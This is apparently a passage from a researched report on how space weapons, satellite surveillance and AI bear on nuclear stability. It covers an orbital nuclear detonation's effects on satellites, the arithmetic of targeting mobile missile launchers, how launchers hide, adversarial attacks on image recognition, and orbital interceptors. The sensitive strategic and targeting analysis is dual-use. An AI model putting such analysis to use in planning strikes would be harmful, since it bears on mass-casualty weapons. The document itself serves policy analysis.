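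The best evidence of what such a weapon would do comes from a test called Starfish Prime. On 9 July 1962 the United States exploded a 1.4-megaton device about 400 kilometres above Johnston Atoll in the Pacific.

Space has no air to carry a blast wave, so the first harm to satellites comes from radiation, mostly X-rays. Petersen, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of a Nuclear Detonation in Low Earth Orbit*, assume that X-rays carry 70 percent of the bomb's energy, *Y*. This energy spreads out over a growing sphere, so at a distance *R* each square metre receives

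0.7 × *Y* / (4π*R*²).

A one-megaton explosion releases about 4.2 × 10¹⁵ joules, which exposes a satellite 2,400 kilometres away to about 40 joules per square metre. Petersen and colleagues count any satellite that receives this much as permanently disabled. At twice the distance, the exposure falls to a quarter, and the Earth shields satellites on its far side. In their main case, X-rays disable only 2.9 percent of the satellites in low orbit.

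The electromagnetic pulse mainly endangers equipment on the ground. Gamma rays from the explosion knock electrons out of air molecules in the upper atmosphere. The Earth's magnetic field bends the electrons' paths, which makes them give off a short, powerful burst of radio waves. The pulse from Starfish Prime disrupted power grids and radio communications in Hawaii, hundreds of miles away.

Trapped electrons do most of the damage in orbit. The bomb's radioactive debris emits electrons as it decays, and the Earth's magnetic field captures many of them. These electrons spiral along magnetic field lines, turn back where the field strengthens near the Earth, and gradually drift around the planet, forming an artificial radiation belt. A satellite on the far side of the Earth during the explosion escapes the X-rays but then flies through this belt repeatedly. According to Salembier, Starfish Prime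 crippled about a third of the 22 satellites operating at the time. Some of its electrons persisted for several years, so they could also damage satellites launched after the test.

### The same explosion today

More than 13,000 satellites occupy low Earth orbit. Petersen and colleagues modelled a one-megaton explosion 500 kilometres above the South Atlantic. In the most intense part of the resulting radiation belt, a satellite shielded by two millimetres of aluminium would absorb about 30 rads of radiation per second. At that rate, it would reach 40,000 rads, the assumed failure dose, in 22 minutes. Satellites spend only part of each orbit in the belt, usually in weaker regions, so failures take days. In the model, 25 percent of satellites are disabled after one day and 78 percent after three.

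| Size of explosion | Satellites disabled if they fail at 40,000 rads | Satellites disabled if they fail at 120,000 rads |
|---|---|---|
| 1 megaton | 98% within a week | 72% within a week, 97% within 15 days |
| 100 kilotons | 90% within about a month | 90% within about three months |
| 10 kilotons | 92% within a year | 19% within a year |

These figures are close to a worst case. The Earth's magnetic field is weak over the South Atlantic, and an explosion there packs the electrons into a small region that crosses the busiest orbits. Explosions over parts of the Indian Ocean and Indonesia would create no lasting belt, because the electrons would drift into the atmosphere. An attacker could choose the location, and could detonate a weapon already in orbit when it passed over the right place.

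The model also uses the same radiation tolerance, 40,000 rads, for every satellite. That is roughly the average for a fleet in which 90 percent of satellites are civilian and fail at 10,000 rads, and 10 percent are military and fail at 300,000. In such a fleet, the civilian satellites would fail sooner than the model predicts and the hardened military ones much later, so the 98 percent figure is a poor guide to the military satellites that would matter most in a nuclear crisis.

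Disabled satellites can no longer steer away from one another. The model predicts about 19 collisions in the first year, compared with about one without an explosion. The first three or so collisions would leave about 2,400 new fragments at least ten centimetres across.

### Where the nuclear satellites are

The main US satellites for nuclear warning and command orbit far above the danger zone, in geostationary orbit at about 36,000 kilometres. By the formula above, an explosion at 500 kilometres would expose them to less than 0.5% of the X-rays needed to disable them. The electrons from the South Atlantic explosion would stay on magnetic field lines that rise only about 3,000 kilometres above the Earth, well below the GPS satellites that carry sensors to detect nuclear explosions. Warning satellites in elliptical orbits come closer to the Earth and might pass briefly through the electron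 belt on each circuit.

Glare from a nuclear explosion would affect a satellite's sensors even from far away. Salembier writes that an explosion would blind any optical sensor pointed at it, and warning satellites constantly look at the Earth. If that is right, a single explosion could interrupt part of the American warning system without damaging the rest of the satellites. How long the interruption would last depends on the sensors' design, which is secret.

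The United States is also moving some of this work into low orbit, where it is deploying hundreds of satellites for missile warning, missile tracking and military communications. A nuclear explosion could disable most of them within weeks, despite their numbers. The United States would be safer with a mixture of orbits than with low orbit alone.

### The treaties and the veto

Article IV of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty forbids states to place in orbit "any objects carrying nuclear weapons". Russia would plainly break the treaty if it launched Sputnik-S with a warhead on board. Building the weapon on the ground does not break it, and neither did launching Cosmos 2553 if the satellite carried no warhead. The treaty has no procedure for inspecting satellites, so other governments would have to prove a violation from their own intelligence.

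The United States has overlooked a possible violation of the Outer Space Treaty before. In 1967 the Soviet Union deployed a missile designed to put a warhead into orbit and bring it down on the United States before it completed a full orbit. Stein recounts that the Johnson administration accepted the argument that the treaty covered only full orbits, partly because it valued the treaty and partly because the weapon was too inaccurate to threaten US nuclear forces. That argument would not cover a weapon that stayed in orbit for months.

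The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty, which ended tests like Starfish Prime, prohibits nuclear explosions in outer space. It is less clear whether the ban applies in wartime. President Kennedy assured the Senate that year that the treaty did not limit his authority to use nuclear weapons in defence of the United States and its allies. Russia is a party to both treaties.

On 24 April 2024 Russia vetoed a UN Security Council draft resolution from the United States and Japan that thirteen of the fifteen members supported. The draft reaffirmed the Outer Space Treaty's ban on placing nuclear weapons in orbit and called on states not to develop weapons designed to be placed there. The treaty does not forbid such development. Russia argued that a ban should cover every kind of weapon in space, and in May the Council rejected a Russian draft along those lines. The veto is weak evidence that Russia plans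 to deploy the weapon, since a government with such a plan could have voted for the resolution and ignored it. But the veto did let Russia avoid endorsing a call to stop development.

### Why Russia might want the weapon

One explanation for the weapon is that Russia has no other way to destroy a very large constellation. SpaceX had more than 7,000 Starlink satellites in orbit by March 2025, far too many to shoot down individually. Stein reviewed articles in *Military Thought*, a journal affiliated with the Russian Defence Ministry, that describe Starlink and commercial imaging satellites as legitimate targets. He thinks the ideas in them "almost certainly" influenced the decision to test a nuclear-armed satellite. The timing weakens this claim, because the articles he cites on commercial satellites appeared in October 2022 or later, after the launch of Cosmos 2553. The countermeasures he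 summarises are also non-nuclear, and include lasers, precision strikes on ground stations and jammer satellites placed in Starlink's orbits. The articles show that Russian officers worry about constellations, but not that they have chosen a nuclear weapon to counter them.

Missile defence better explains the programme's origins. In the 1980s the Soviet Union expanded its anti-satellite work in response to President Reagan's plan for interceptors in space. The current US plan for interceptors in orbit, Golden Dome, came too late to explain Cosmos 2553, but it gives Russia a new reason to continue. A nuclear explosion could disable both the interceptors and the satellites that track missiles for them. Russia might therefore see the weapon as a way to protect its second-strike capability, while the United States might see it as preparation for a first strike.

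Russia might also want the weapon for coercion, without intending to use it. In 2024 the United States launched 2,221 satellites and Russia 60, so the United States has much more to lose. An opinion article in The Hill, *Putin’s high-stakes space gamble aims to bring the US to the table*, interprets the programme as a way to force Washington into negotiations. Russia's denials don't fit this explanation well, because a threat works only if the other side believes it. However, US intelligence agencies have largely removed this difficulty by publicising the weapon themselves.

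None of these purposes requires a weapon in orbit, because a missile launched from Russia could also carry a warhead into space. Podvig says that keeping a weapon in orbit "is not the best way to do it". The weapon may break down there, as Cosmos 2553 apparently did. But Russia could detonate an orbital weapon without a missile launch that US sensors might mistake for an attack on American territory, and the weapon's presence overhead would be a constant reminder of the threat.

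### How it could lead to a wider nuclear war

A launch alone could start a crisis. Meduza reports that US intelligence sees virtually no effective way to counter such a satellite once it is in orbit, but a German military representative has proposed developing weapons that could. If the United States tried to disable it, Russia might fear a wider attack on its forces. *How to Better Deter Russia in Orbit*, Payload's summary of a study by the US think tank Atlantic Council, says that Russia's worries about its vulnerability make it more likely to mistake US actions in orbit for an attempt to disarm it.

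After an explosion, the satellites would fail slowly, giving leaders more time than a missile alarm would. In the model by Petersen and colleagues, half the satellites still work after 1.9 days and almost none work after two weeks. But commanders who expected to lose their communications and tracking satellites within days would have a reason to act while they still had them. This resembles the damage-limitation window that Acton describes, except that the government would know roughly when it would close.

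The victim would also have to decide how to respond to a nuclear attack that had killed few people directly. Retaliating against a Russian city would be far out of proportion, while a purely conventional response might suggest that nuclear use in space was tolerable. Raju and Wan note that the 2018 US nuclear review included attacks on civilian infrastructure among those that might justify nuclear retaliation. A limited nuclear strike on a Russian military target would therefore be within declared US policy. Russia would then have to decide how to respond to a nuclear attack on its own territory.

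### Reasons to doubt it

William Alberque, a former head of NATO's nuclear non-proliferation centre, told Newsweek that the explosion would probably destroy Russia's own satellite constellations along with those of its partners, including China. The explosion would also endanger Russian cosmonauts aboard the International Space Station. China had more than 800 satellites in 2025, and Russia has come to depend on trade with it. CSIS's *Is There a Path to Counter Russia's Space Weapons?* argues that China and India have unique leverage to persuade Russia to give up weapons of this kind.

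According to Payload's summary, Russia may be more willing than others to accept damage to its own satellites for strategic gain. This seems plausible if Russia were losing a war against an enemy that depended on satellites more than Russia did, but much less plausible in peacetime or a minor crisis. The harm to China is a stronger argument against using the weapon than against deploying it, since the weapon damages no satellites while it sits in orbit.

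The United States would also still be able to retaliate after the explosion, so it would feel little pressure to fire its missiles before losing them. Stein describes attacks on US satellites as part of Russia's plan for the start of a nuclear war. If so, an explosion in orbit would more likely accompany a decision to fight such a war than cause one. The most worrying case is one in which Russia, desperate to win a conventional war, set off the explosion as a limited step but the United States did not see it as limited.

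### What AI adds

AI can make satellites more valuable targets. Stein finds that Russian military writers are particularly concerned about commercial radar satellites, which can image the ground through clouds and some kinds of camouflage. Machine learning that sorts the images quickly makes these satellites more useful to an enemy, which gives Russia more reason to destroy them. But those writers discuss Starlink most, and it matters in war mainly because it carries messages. Russia would have just as much reason to attack it if no one used AI to analyse the data it carried.

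The weapon itself has little need for AI, because a nuclear weapon needs less precision than any other anti-satellite weapon. Its X-rays reach satellites thousands of kilometres away, and its electrons spread around the Earth. Starfish Prime crippled satellites in 1962 without being aimed at any of them. One group of Russian writers cited by Stein does expect combat in space to require highly automated spacecraft, but their reason is that the manoeuvres demand more precision than human pilots can manage.

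Software could matter more in the days after an explosion, when radiation would add noise to the sensors of satellites passing through the radiation belt. A machine-learning program might misclassify that noise as missile launches. This is conjecture, and a program using fixed rules could make the same error.

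## Finding mobile missiles with satellites and machine learning

Satellites can endanger nuclear weapons by helping an attacker find hidden missiles. China, Russia and North Korea keep some missiles on trucks to protect them. Strategists call such a truck a transporter erector launcher because it carries the missile, raises it upright and fires it.

Mobility has become more valuable as missiles have become more accurate. According to the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, a warhead from a US submarine had about a 9 percent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and has about a 90 percent chance now. Accuracy does not help an attacker who does not know where a mobile launcher is. A country that can keep enough launchers hidden can therefore retaliate even if it loses every silo.

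Of the cases so far, this one most plausibly depends on nuclear weapons, AI and space together. Aircraft cannot safely patrol over Russia or China, so satellites must supply most of the images. People cannot search those images quickly enough. An analyst who checked one square kilometre every second, without stopping, would need 111 days to cover China's area of about 9.6 million square kilometres once. Software could split the work among many processors and finish while the images were still useful. The search would also bear directly on the nuclear balance, because mobile missiles are part of a second-strike force.

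### Lieber and Press's argument

In *The New Era of Counterforce*, the American political scientists Lieber and Press (2017) made the best-known case that mobile missiles are losing their protection. They argued that new technology was undermining states' ability to hide and protect their arsenals. In the 1991 Gulf War, the US-led coalition had enormous difficulty finding Iraq's mobile missiles. Since then, the United States has acquired better radar satellites, drones and ground sensors, and it can process their data and send it to commanders much faster. Lieber and Press concluded that Washington should improve its counterforce weapons and avoid cutting its nuclear arsenal.

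Their main example was North Korea. *Article Review 88* (Ludvik, 2017) describes how they mapped the country's roads and estimated how much of the road network would be visible to sensors. The model relies on satellites passing over the roads every 24 minutes, with help from drones and other aircraft. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) identifies this as one of the argument's two key assumptions, because missile crews would be using concealment and deception at the same time. A launcher moving at 40 kilometres an hour could travel 16 kilometres between passes.

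Ludvik also points to a footnote in which Lieber and Press accept that their result does not apply directly to Russia or China. Size is an obvious reason, since aircraft outside North Korea's borders can see much of the country but aircraft outside Russia's or China's borders cannot see much of Siberia or western China.

Lieber and Press mostly claim that hiding is getting harder, not that it has become impossible. In their Belfer Center brief, they still call finding mobile forces "a major challenge". They expect the most powerful countries to keep survivable forces, while weaker ones with small arsenals struggle to do so. How much harder hiding has become depends on the engineering.

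### From an image to a strike

The US Air Force divides an attack on a moving target into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Air University's *Mobile Nuclear Posture, CONUS Deployment Constraints, and Movement Security* uses these steps to describe the problem other countries' mobile missiles pose for the United States. A sensor first has to detect a vehicle, and software or an analyst has to identify it as a missile launcher rather than a fuel tanker. The sensors then have to follow it, or find it again after it moves. Its location has to reach a commander who can order an attack, and the weapon has to arrive before the location is out of date.

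Every minute between the last sighting and the weapon's arrival makes the attack harder. If a launcher can move in any direction at speed *v*, then after a time *t* it may be anywhere within an area of

π(*vt*)².

Because the time is squared, doubling the delay quadruples the area. The table assumes a launcher moving at 40 kilometres an hour, and a warhead that destroys any launcher within three kilometres of the explosion. (The three kilometres are an assumption for the arithmetic.)

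| Time since last sighting | Area the launcher could be in | Fewest warheads to cover it | Stretch of road, if it must stay on one | Fewest warheads to cover the road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 35 km² | 2 | 7 km | 2 |
| 10 minutes | 140 km² | 5 | 13 km | 3 |
| 30 minutes | 1,260 km² | 45 | 40 km | 7 |
| 60 minutes | 5,030 km² | 178 | 80 km | 14 |

The true numbers for open country would be somewhat higher, because the circles of destruction have to overlap to leave no gaps. *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability* (Fetter and Sankaran, 2024) gives estimates close to the 30-minute figures. It estimates that an attacker would need between several and a dozen warheads for a launcher confined to a single road, and at least several dozen for one that can use many roads or leave them. At 45 warheads each, destroying 100 launchers would require 4,500 warheads, nearly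 three times the 1,550 that New START allowed each side to deploy.

Most of the delay is the attacking missile's flight time, which Fetter and Sankaran put at 20 to 40 minutes for long-range ballistic missiles and at hours for cruise missiles aimed at targets inside Russia or China. Even if satellites, software and commanders worked instantly, the launcher could use that time to drive away if its crew knew or suspected that an attack was coming.

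An attacker could in principle send the launcher's new position to a missile already in flight. The United States has not given its nuclear missiles this ability, because an enemy might jam the signal or use it to divert the warhead. Its ballistic missile warheads also cannot manoeuvre once the missile has released them, about ten minutes after launch. Hitting a launcher that moves during the missile's flight would therefore take a new generation of long-range missiles as well as better satellites.

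Horowitz warns against treating a located launcher as a destroyed one. The attacker still has to pass on the location and launch its weapons, and the launcher moves in the meantime. He thinks that assuming tracking and striking will happen at the same moment "places a lot of faith in uncertain technologies".

### What satellites can observe

Satellites with ordinary cameras have become much cheaper and can see finer detail. The French SPOT satellites of the 1980s and early 1990s cost $200 million to build and could distinguish objects about ten metres across. The US company Planet now operates satellites that cost less than $5 million each and can distinguish objects half a metre across. Its 21 SkySats can photograph a given place about six times a day on average, and the company plans to raise this to as many as 30.

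Satellite cameras need daylight and fairly clear skies, and over land they have both only about 30 percent of the time. Fetter and Sankaran checked the weather for every hour of 2021 at four US bases, two for submarines and two for bombers. A satellite camera could have observed all four at once in only 64 of the year's 8,760 hours. They conclude that even continuous photography from orbit should not seriously threaten a nuclear deterrent.

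Radar works at night and through cloud, so tracking depends on it. A radar satellite can operate in two main ways:

- In imaging mode, it combines echoes collected as it moves along its orbit, which gives the sharpness of a much larger antenna. It can image a parked launcher, but at high resolution it covers only a small area at a time.
- In moving-target mode, it looks for the slight change in frequency that a moving vehicle causes in the echo. It can cover more ground, but a launcher that stops disappears from the data.

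The second method is hard to use from space because the satellite moves at about 7.5 kilometres a second. A truck travelling at 40 kilometres an hour moves at roughly 0.15 percent of that speed, so its motion affects the echo far less than the satellite's does. Canada's RADARSAT-2 nevertheless detected cars moving as slowly as eight kilometres an hour.

In 2007 the US Congressional Budget Office studied a satellite constellation for finding mobile missile launchers. The most capable version had 21 satellites and would have cost $33–46 billion to design and build, plus a similar sum to operate for 20 years. Fetter and Sankaran report that this version could have imaged a given area at one-metre resolution only 20 to 40 percent of the time. Its moving-target radar would have done better, at 40 to 67 percent, but only against fairly fast vehicles and under the most optimistic assumptions. Imaging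 an area 75 percent of the time would have taken 88 satellites. Congress had already questioned the cost and cancelled an early military programme of this kind.

In *Hide and Seek*, a 2021 doctoral thesis at MIT, MacDonald simulated both the search for mobile missile launchers and the attack on them. The model placed radar satellites in various orbits, estimated how uncertain the attacker would be about each launcher's position, and planned nuclear strikes to cover the places where the launchers might be. Tracking the launchers took at least 50 satellites, at a total cost of a few hundred billion dollars.

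Prices are the part of these estimates most likely to become outdated. Launching a kilogram into low orbit cost about $65,000 on the Space Shuttle and costs about $1,500 on SpaceX's Falcon Heavy. The Finnish company ICEYE builds imaging radar satellites for $5–10 million each, but each one searches only about one-hundredth as much ground per orbit as a satellite in the 2007 study. Matching all 21 of the large satellites would take some 2,100 small ones, costing roughly $10–20 billion to build. This would save money and leave much shorter gaps in coverage, but it is still a very large constellation to build for a capability that the defender may be able to defeat cheaply.

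#### American and Chinese programmes

The US Space Force is seeking satellites that can track moving targets on the ground. In AFCEA's *Warning Systems Enabled by Medium-Earth Orbit Are Crucial*, Lieutenant General DeAnna Burt describes the aim as tracking threats in real time from space and relaying their positions to "the shooters on the ground, at sea and in the air". This would shorten tracking and communication, the third and fourth steps of the chain. Burt is describing a goal, and she does not say how many satellites can do this now or how often they would lose a target.

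Fetter and Sankaran report that China launched more than 400 satellites in about two years, as part of an effort to use them for military surveillance and targeting. China has less use for tracking missile launchers in the United States, because US land-based missiles sit in about 400 silos at known locations. Its satellites are more likely to track ships, aircraft and dispersed bombers.

Both countries are building these satellites mainly for conventional war. A radar that can follow a column of tanks can also follow a missile launcher, and the launcher's owner cannot tell from the satellite which one the operator wants to follow. The tracking satellites are entangled like the warning satellites, and a Chinese attack on them to protect ships could open the damage-limitation window that Acton describes.

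### Telling a launcher from a truck

Machine learning applies to the second step, identification. The United States has used it for similar work since 2017, when Project Maven began searching drone video from Iraq and Syria for targets. In 2018 Reuters reported on a secret Pentagon programme to have software search satellite images and other data for signs of missile launch preparations in North Korea and elsewhere.

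The main difficulty is that launchers are rare. Fetter and Sankaran cite an estimate that a program which mistakes only 0.01 percent of other vehicles for launchers could still produce about 100 false targets for every real one. This follows if there are about a million other vehicles for each launcher. For 100 launchers, the program would report 10,000 false targets, far too many to attack.

A truck that resembles a launcher in one image will probably resemble one in the next, so checking a second image removes fewer false targets than it would if the program's errors were unrelated. With unrelated errors, only about one in 100 million ordinary vehicles would be mistaken for a launcher twice, leaving one false target for every 100 real launchers. Analysts can avoid more false targets by using different kinds of evidence, such as radio signals, or by searching only the roads near known missile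 bases.

Image-recognition programs can also fail when conditions change. In a 2021 experiment, the US Air Force trained one on images of a single surface-to-surface missile seen at an oblique angle. It worked well until testers gave it images of several missiles seen from almost directly above. It was then right about 25 percent of the time but reported 90 percent confidence. Image recognition has improved since, but the false confidence is still relevant because a commander deciding whether to attack would see the 90 percent figure and have no way of learning the true accuracy first.

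The defender can cause such failures deliberately. Small changes to an image, sometimes too slight for a person to notice, can make a program misclassify it. Researchers have also altered physical objects, such as stop signs, to fool automated cars. The defender does not need a copy of the program. It can train a substitute on the same task, find changes that fool the substitute, and expect many of them to fool the original as well. In 2020 one group defeated 13 recently proposed defences against such changes. Fetter and Sankaran note that neither side is guaranteed to win, since attacks also fail against some defences.

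During the Gulf War, Iraqi missiles broke up as they fell, and the debris confused the software of the US Patriot air defence system, even though Iraq had not intended it. Engineers needed eleven software modifications to make the system work, which they could make because the war lasted for weeks. An attack on an enemy's nuclear forces, however, has to work the first time.

### Getting all of them

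An attacker who wants to escape retaliation has to destroy nearly the whole force at once. Suppose it has a 95 percent chance of destroying each of 100 launchers, and that success against one does not affect success against another. On average five launchers survive. The chance of destroying all 100 is

0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.006,

or about 0.6 percent. For an even chance of destroying all of them, the attacker would need to succeed against each launcher 99.3 percent of the time.

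Destroying even 95 percent of mobile launchers requires every step of the attack to be highly reliable. If detection, identification, tracking, communication and the strike each succeed 99 percent of the time, the whole chain succeeds 95.1 percent of the time (0.99⁵). If each step succeeds 90 percent of the time, the chain succeeds only 59 percent of the time, and about 41 of 100 launchers survive.

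Failures may be related, because if one program identifies every launcher, a single trick might hide them all. In the extreme case, the attacker has a 95 percent chance of destroying the whole force and a 5 percent chance of missing it all. Five of 100 launchers still survive on average, but the attack's success now depends on whether the software works. A reckless government might prefer those odds to near-certain retaliation from a few missiles.

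The sensors also have to locate all the launchers at the same time. The Stanton Foundation's *Stanton 2021 Nuclear Security Grant Program*, a sample research proposal with tentative findings, criticises earlier studies for asking whether one sensor can track one target. Some launchers will always be under cover when the attacker decides whether to strike, so the attacker has to track the entire force for days or even weeks beforehand, including at night and in bad weather.

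These figures are stronger evidence that a first strike would fail to destroy every launcher than that no government would attempt one. A government that already believed nuclear war was certain might settle for destroying 80 launchers out of 100, because the remaining 20 would do less damage than all 100. Missile defences might also stop some of the surviving missiles. Both effects would lower L1, the expected loss from striking first in the earlier model of whether to strike first or wait. Tracking can therefore make a crisis more dangerous long before it is good enough to let an attacker destroy every launcher.

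An attacker that destroyed every missile truck might still face missile submarines, which satellites are much worse at finding. A fast submarine near the surface raises waves of 10 to 20 centimetres, but Fetter and Sankaran calculate that radar could detect them only if its operator already knew where to point it. A submarine travelling at five knots 100 metres down produces no detectable waves. Conventional magnetic sensors can find a quiet missile submarine a few hundred metres away, and quantum sensors might extend this to a few kilometres, which is still a very short range in an ocean. However, according to the Belfer Center brief, the United States at times during the Cold War trailed every Soviet missile submarine on patrol. Ludvik objects that secrecy about today's submarines makes it uncertain how far that record still applies. Machine learning could help sort faint underwater signals,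 and Horowitz discusses placing sensors and underwater drones where submarines have to pass. He doubts that this would work soon, because the drones would have little power, communication under water is difficult, and even a few narrow passages would need a very large number of sensors.

### How launchers can hide

Satellite orbits are predictable, so the owner of a mobile force knows when satellites will be overhead. In the sample proposal from the Stanton Foundation, a crew could use this by hiding its launcher during each pass and driving only in the gaps between passes. The launcher can move tens of kilometres unseen in a gap of tens of minutes, and after a few such moves the attacker has lost it. More satellites shorten the gaps, but the launcher stays lost for as long as its crew is willing to remain under cover. The best cover is a tunnel, which neither cameras nor radar satellites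 can see into. If the tunnel has several exits, an attacker who watched the launcher enter still does not know where it will come out.

Decoys do the opposite, adding false launchers for the software to find. Making the real launcher look ordinary may be cheaper still. In the 1980s the Soviet Union had a programme to develop a mobile intercontinental missile inside a vehicle that looked like a common goods truck and weighed about the same as a loaded one. Fetter and Sankaran argue that even the sharpest satellite image could not have told it apart from the hundreds of thousands of similar trucks on Soviet roads.

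AI can help hide mobile missiles as well as find them. Satellites can locate a launcher by its radio signals, but generative AI could produce large numbers of convincing false transmissions. Fetter and Sankaran think a country could deploy hundreds of decoy transmitters for each real one quite cheaply. Crews can also avoid radio by communicating over land lines or by laser.

Countries with mobile missiles could also jam the satellites' radar. Only radar can search wide areas at night and through cloud, so jamming it would prevent such searches in those conditions. MacDonald found that several such countermeasures were cheap or already available, and concluded that radar satellites were unlikely to pose a meaningful threat to mobile missiles. Countermeasures are a stronger objection than the cost of the satellites, because they would still work if the satellites were free.

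The defender could also attack the satellites. Shooting down a few would achieve little against a constellation of hundreds, and Russia's reported nuclear weapon would take several days to disable most satellites in low orbit. That is too slow to protect launchers from missiles already on their way, though it might help early in a long crisis. Any such attack would also alarm the United States, for the reasons Acton gives.

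An attacker cannot easily find out in advance how well the hiding works. Countries have little reason to rehearse all their concealment methods in peacetime where foreign satellites can see them, so the attacker cannot train or test its software against those methods. In Inside Science's *Playing Nuclear Chess with North Korea* (2017), Jeffrey Lewis, an expert on North Korea's missiles, questioned whether the United States could reliably combine so much data and deliver it in time to the people who would have to act. He added that North Korea would develop its own countermeasures.

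### If AI speeds up weapons research

Most of these limits reflect what engineers can build today at a price governments will pay. The blogger pimpale argues in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that AI could change this by doing much of the research and design itself. In pimpale's view, the technologies for a disarming strike already exist in some form but are too expensive or too slow to deploy on the necessary scale. Pimpale considers technical feasibility and leaves aside whether any government would want to try.

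This scenario assumes that AI progress continues at roughly its recent pace into the 2030s, until AI can do almost all programming and routine office work. It also assumes that either the United States or China gains a clear lead over the other, and that the cost of satellites and other space equipment falls by orders of magnitude. Finally, it assumes that the leading country deploys its new systems within two to five years, before its rivals can respond, and builds missile defences that can stop any missiles that survive its first strike.

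The assumption about software looks the safest. Leading models already often finish programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and pimpale did not expect them to complete multi-day tasks on their own until the early 2030s. The assumption about manufacturing looks less safe, because the plan includes about 100,000 interceptors in orbit. Building them in two to five years would mean launching 20,000 to 50,000 a year, while the world launched about 2,800 satellites in 2023. pimpale also accepts that physical experiments will eventually limit the pace of research, however capable AI becomes.

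The easiest attack requires little tracking because Russia and China normally keep their mobile launchers in garrison in peacetime, at locations an attacker already knows. A surprise strike with missiles fired from submarines near the coast, or with weapons in orbit, would hit the garrisons in under ten minutes. The attacker would need satellites to find the launchers only if the victim had already moved them out of garrison. Pimpale thinks AI-powered image analysis could still find most of them, but concedes that defenders can build tunnels and decoys fairly quickly.

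The plan therefore depends on secrecy, but a programme of that size would be hard to hide. The attacker might disguise orbital weapons, for example as data centres, but rivals would notice tens of thousands of launches. They could respond by keeping more missile launchers away from their garrisons, which requires no advanced technology. Faster research would therefore help the attacker design sensors and weapons, but it would help much less against a country that has decided to stay on alert.

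### What fear of tracking can do

A country's leaders cannot see an opponent's secret programmes, so they have to estimate how well it can track their missiles. If they underestimate this ability, they may lose their deterrent, so they have reason to overestimate it. The attacker, uncertain about decoys and tunnels, has reason to doubt that a strike would succeed. Even when both are cautious in this way, the defender may take steps that make war more likely.

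One response is to build more missiles. Suppose a government wants 20 launchers to survive an attack. If it thinks the enemy could destroy 80 percent, it needs 100. If it comes to believe the figure is 95 percent, it needs 400, even if the enemy's real ability has not changed. The enemy then sees an arsenal four times as large and has to guess its purpose. Fetter and Sankaran think a capable country should be able to defeat tracking by hiding, but they are unsure whether governments will trust hiding enough to avoid such a build-up.

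Another response is to keep the missiles readier to fire. A government could adopt launch on warning, which makes false alarms more dangerous, or let local commanders fire if they lose contact with the capital, which weakens control over the weapons. It could also keep more launchers on the road in peacetime, though this would raise the risk of accidents and theft. The Belfer Center brief acknowledges that better US counterforce could provoke arms races and "dangerous deployment modes".

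A more immediate problem arises when launchers disperse from their bases in a crisis. Satellites that cannot follow them through the countryside may still detect them preparing to leave. Fetter and Sankaran warn that this could give an attacker a brief opportunity to strike before the launchers disperse. If, in the earlier model, the attacker would lose 30 by striking before dispersal, 60 by striking afterwards, and 100 by waiting and being attacked, the threshold for striking first is a 30 percent chance of attack before dispersal and a 60 percent chance afterwards. A government that puts the chance at 50 percent would prefer to strike in the first case and wait in the second. The launchers' preparations may also raise its estimate, because they look like preparations for war.

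History gives some reason to doubt that vulnerability leads to attack. Ludvik notes that small nuclear arsenals have never been certain to survive, and that stronger opponents have considered destroying them during crises. None of those crises ended in a disarming strike. He attributes this mainly to conventional deterrence, but also to alliances, norms and geography. However, there have been few such crises, and the stronger side did not have today's sensors in any of them.

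Surveillance can also reduce fear. Satellites that count missiles and observe their bases make a sudden build-up harder to hide, so governments have less need to assume the worst. This matters more now that New START and its inspections have ended.

The disagreement over US policy is partly about whether restraint is possible. The Belfer Center brief argues that the United States will improve its sensors and precise conventional weapons anyway, because it needs them for conventional war, so holding back on counterforce would gain little. The proposal from the Stanton Foundation argues the opposite, because if tracking is unlikely to work, pursuing it would frighten Russia and China without giving the United States a usable advantage. Washington could choose not to buy the new missiles that tracking would require, such as ones that accept a new target in flight, and other governments might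 observe this in its tests. A promise not to look for launchers would be much harder to check, because other governments can count radar satellites but cannot see what software on the ground is searching for.

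## Golden Dome: missile interceptors in orbit under automated control

An attacker who destroys most of an opponent's missiles on the ground could use missile defences to try to stop the rest in flight. Golden Dome, a US programme that President Trump ordered in January 2025, would include satellites in orbit that fire interceptors at enemy missiles within minutes of their launch. People would have almost no time to approve each shot, so this part of the plan depends on automation.

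### Brilliant Pebbles and Parnas's objection

President Reagan announced what became the Strategic Defense Initiative in 1983, hoping to protect the United States from a full-scale Soviet missile attack. Its plans for weapons in orbit eventually centred on Brilliant Pebbles, thousands of small interceptors that would destroy missiles by ramming them. *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, a Foreign Policy Research Institute study by Lair, Lewis and Stein (2026), describes how each pebble would have waited inside a "life jacket", a satellite body whose sensors would have let it detect a launch without help from other satellites. The first phase called for 4,600 pebbles, which their designer priced at $1.1–1.4 million each. The government cancelled the programme in 1993.

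The best-known objection to the Strategic Defense Initiative concerned its software. David Parnas, a software engineer, resigned from a Pentagon advisory panel on the project's computing in 1985 and gave his reasons in a set of short essays, *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*. He argued that nobody could ever trust the battle-management software, which would identify and track missiles and assign weapons to them. Programmers would have to write it without knowing how Soviet missiles and decoys would behave, and only a real attack by hundreds of missiles would test it realistically. Large programs usually become reliable because users find errors and engineers fix them, but this battle would be over in minutes, whereas engineers had weeks to modify the Patriot system's software during the Gulf War.

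Parnas also rejected mathematical proof and AI as solutions. A proof can show that a program meets its specification, but nobody could write a correct specification for an attack that no one had seen. The AI of his day relied on rules of thumb, which worked in familiar cases and failed unpredictably in others.

Other members of the panel thought the software was feasible if the weapons needed little central coordination. Brilliant Pebbles greatly reduced that need by letting each interceptor choose its own target. This would have kept a computer failure on one satellite from disabling the rest, but it would not have protected against a programming error, because every interceptor would have carried the same program.

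### Golden Dome since January 2025

Trump's order called for interceptors in orbit and a defence against missiles of every kind, including Russian and Chinese ones. In May 2025 he said the system would cost $175 billion and be complete within three years, before he left office. According to DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026), the Pentagon now aims for a first working capability by the summer of 2028 and completion in 2035.

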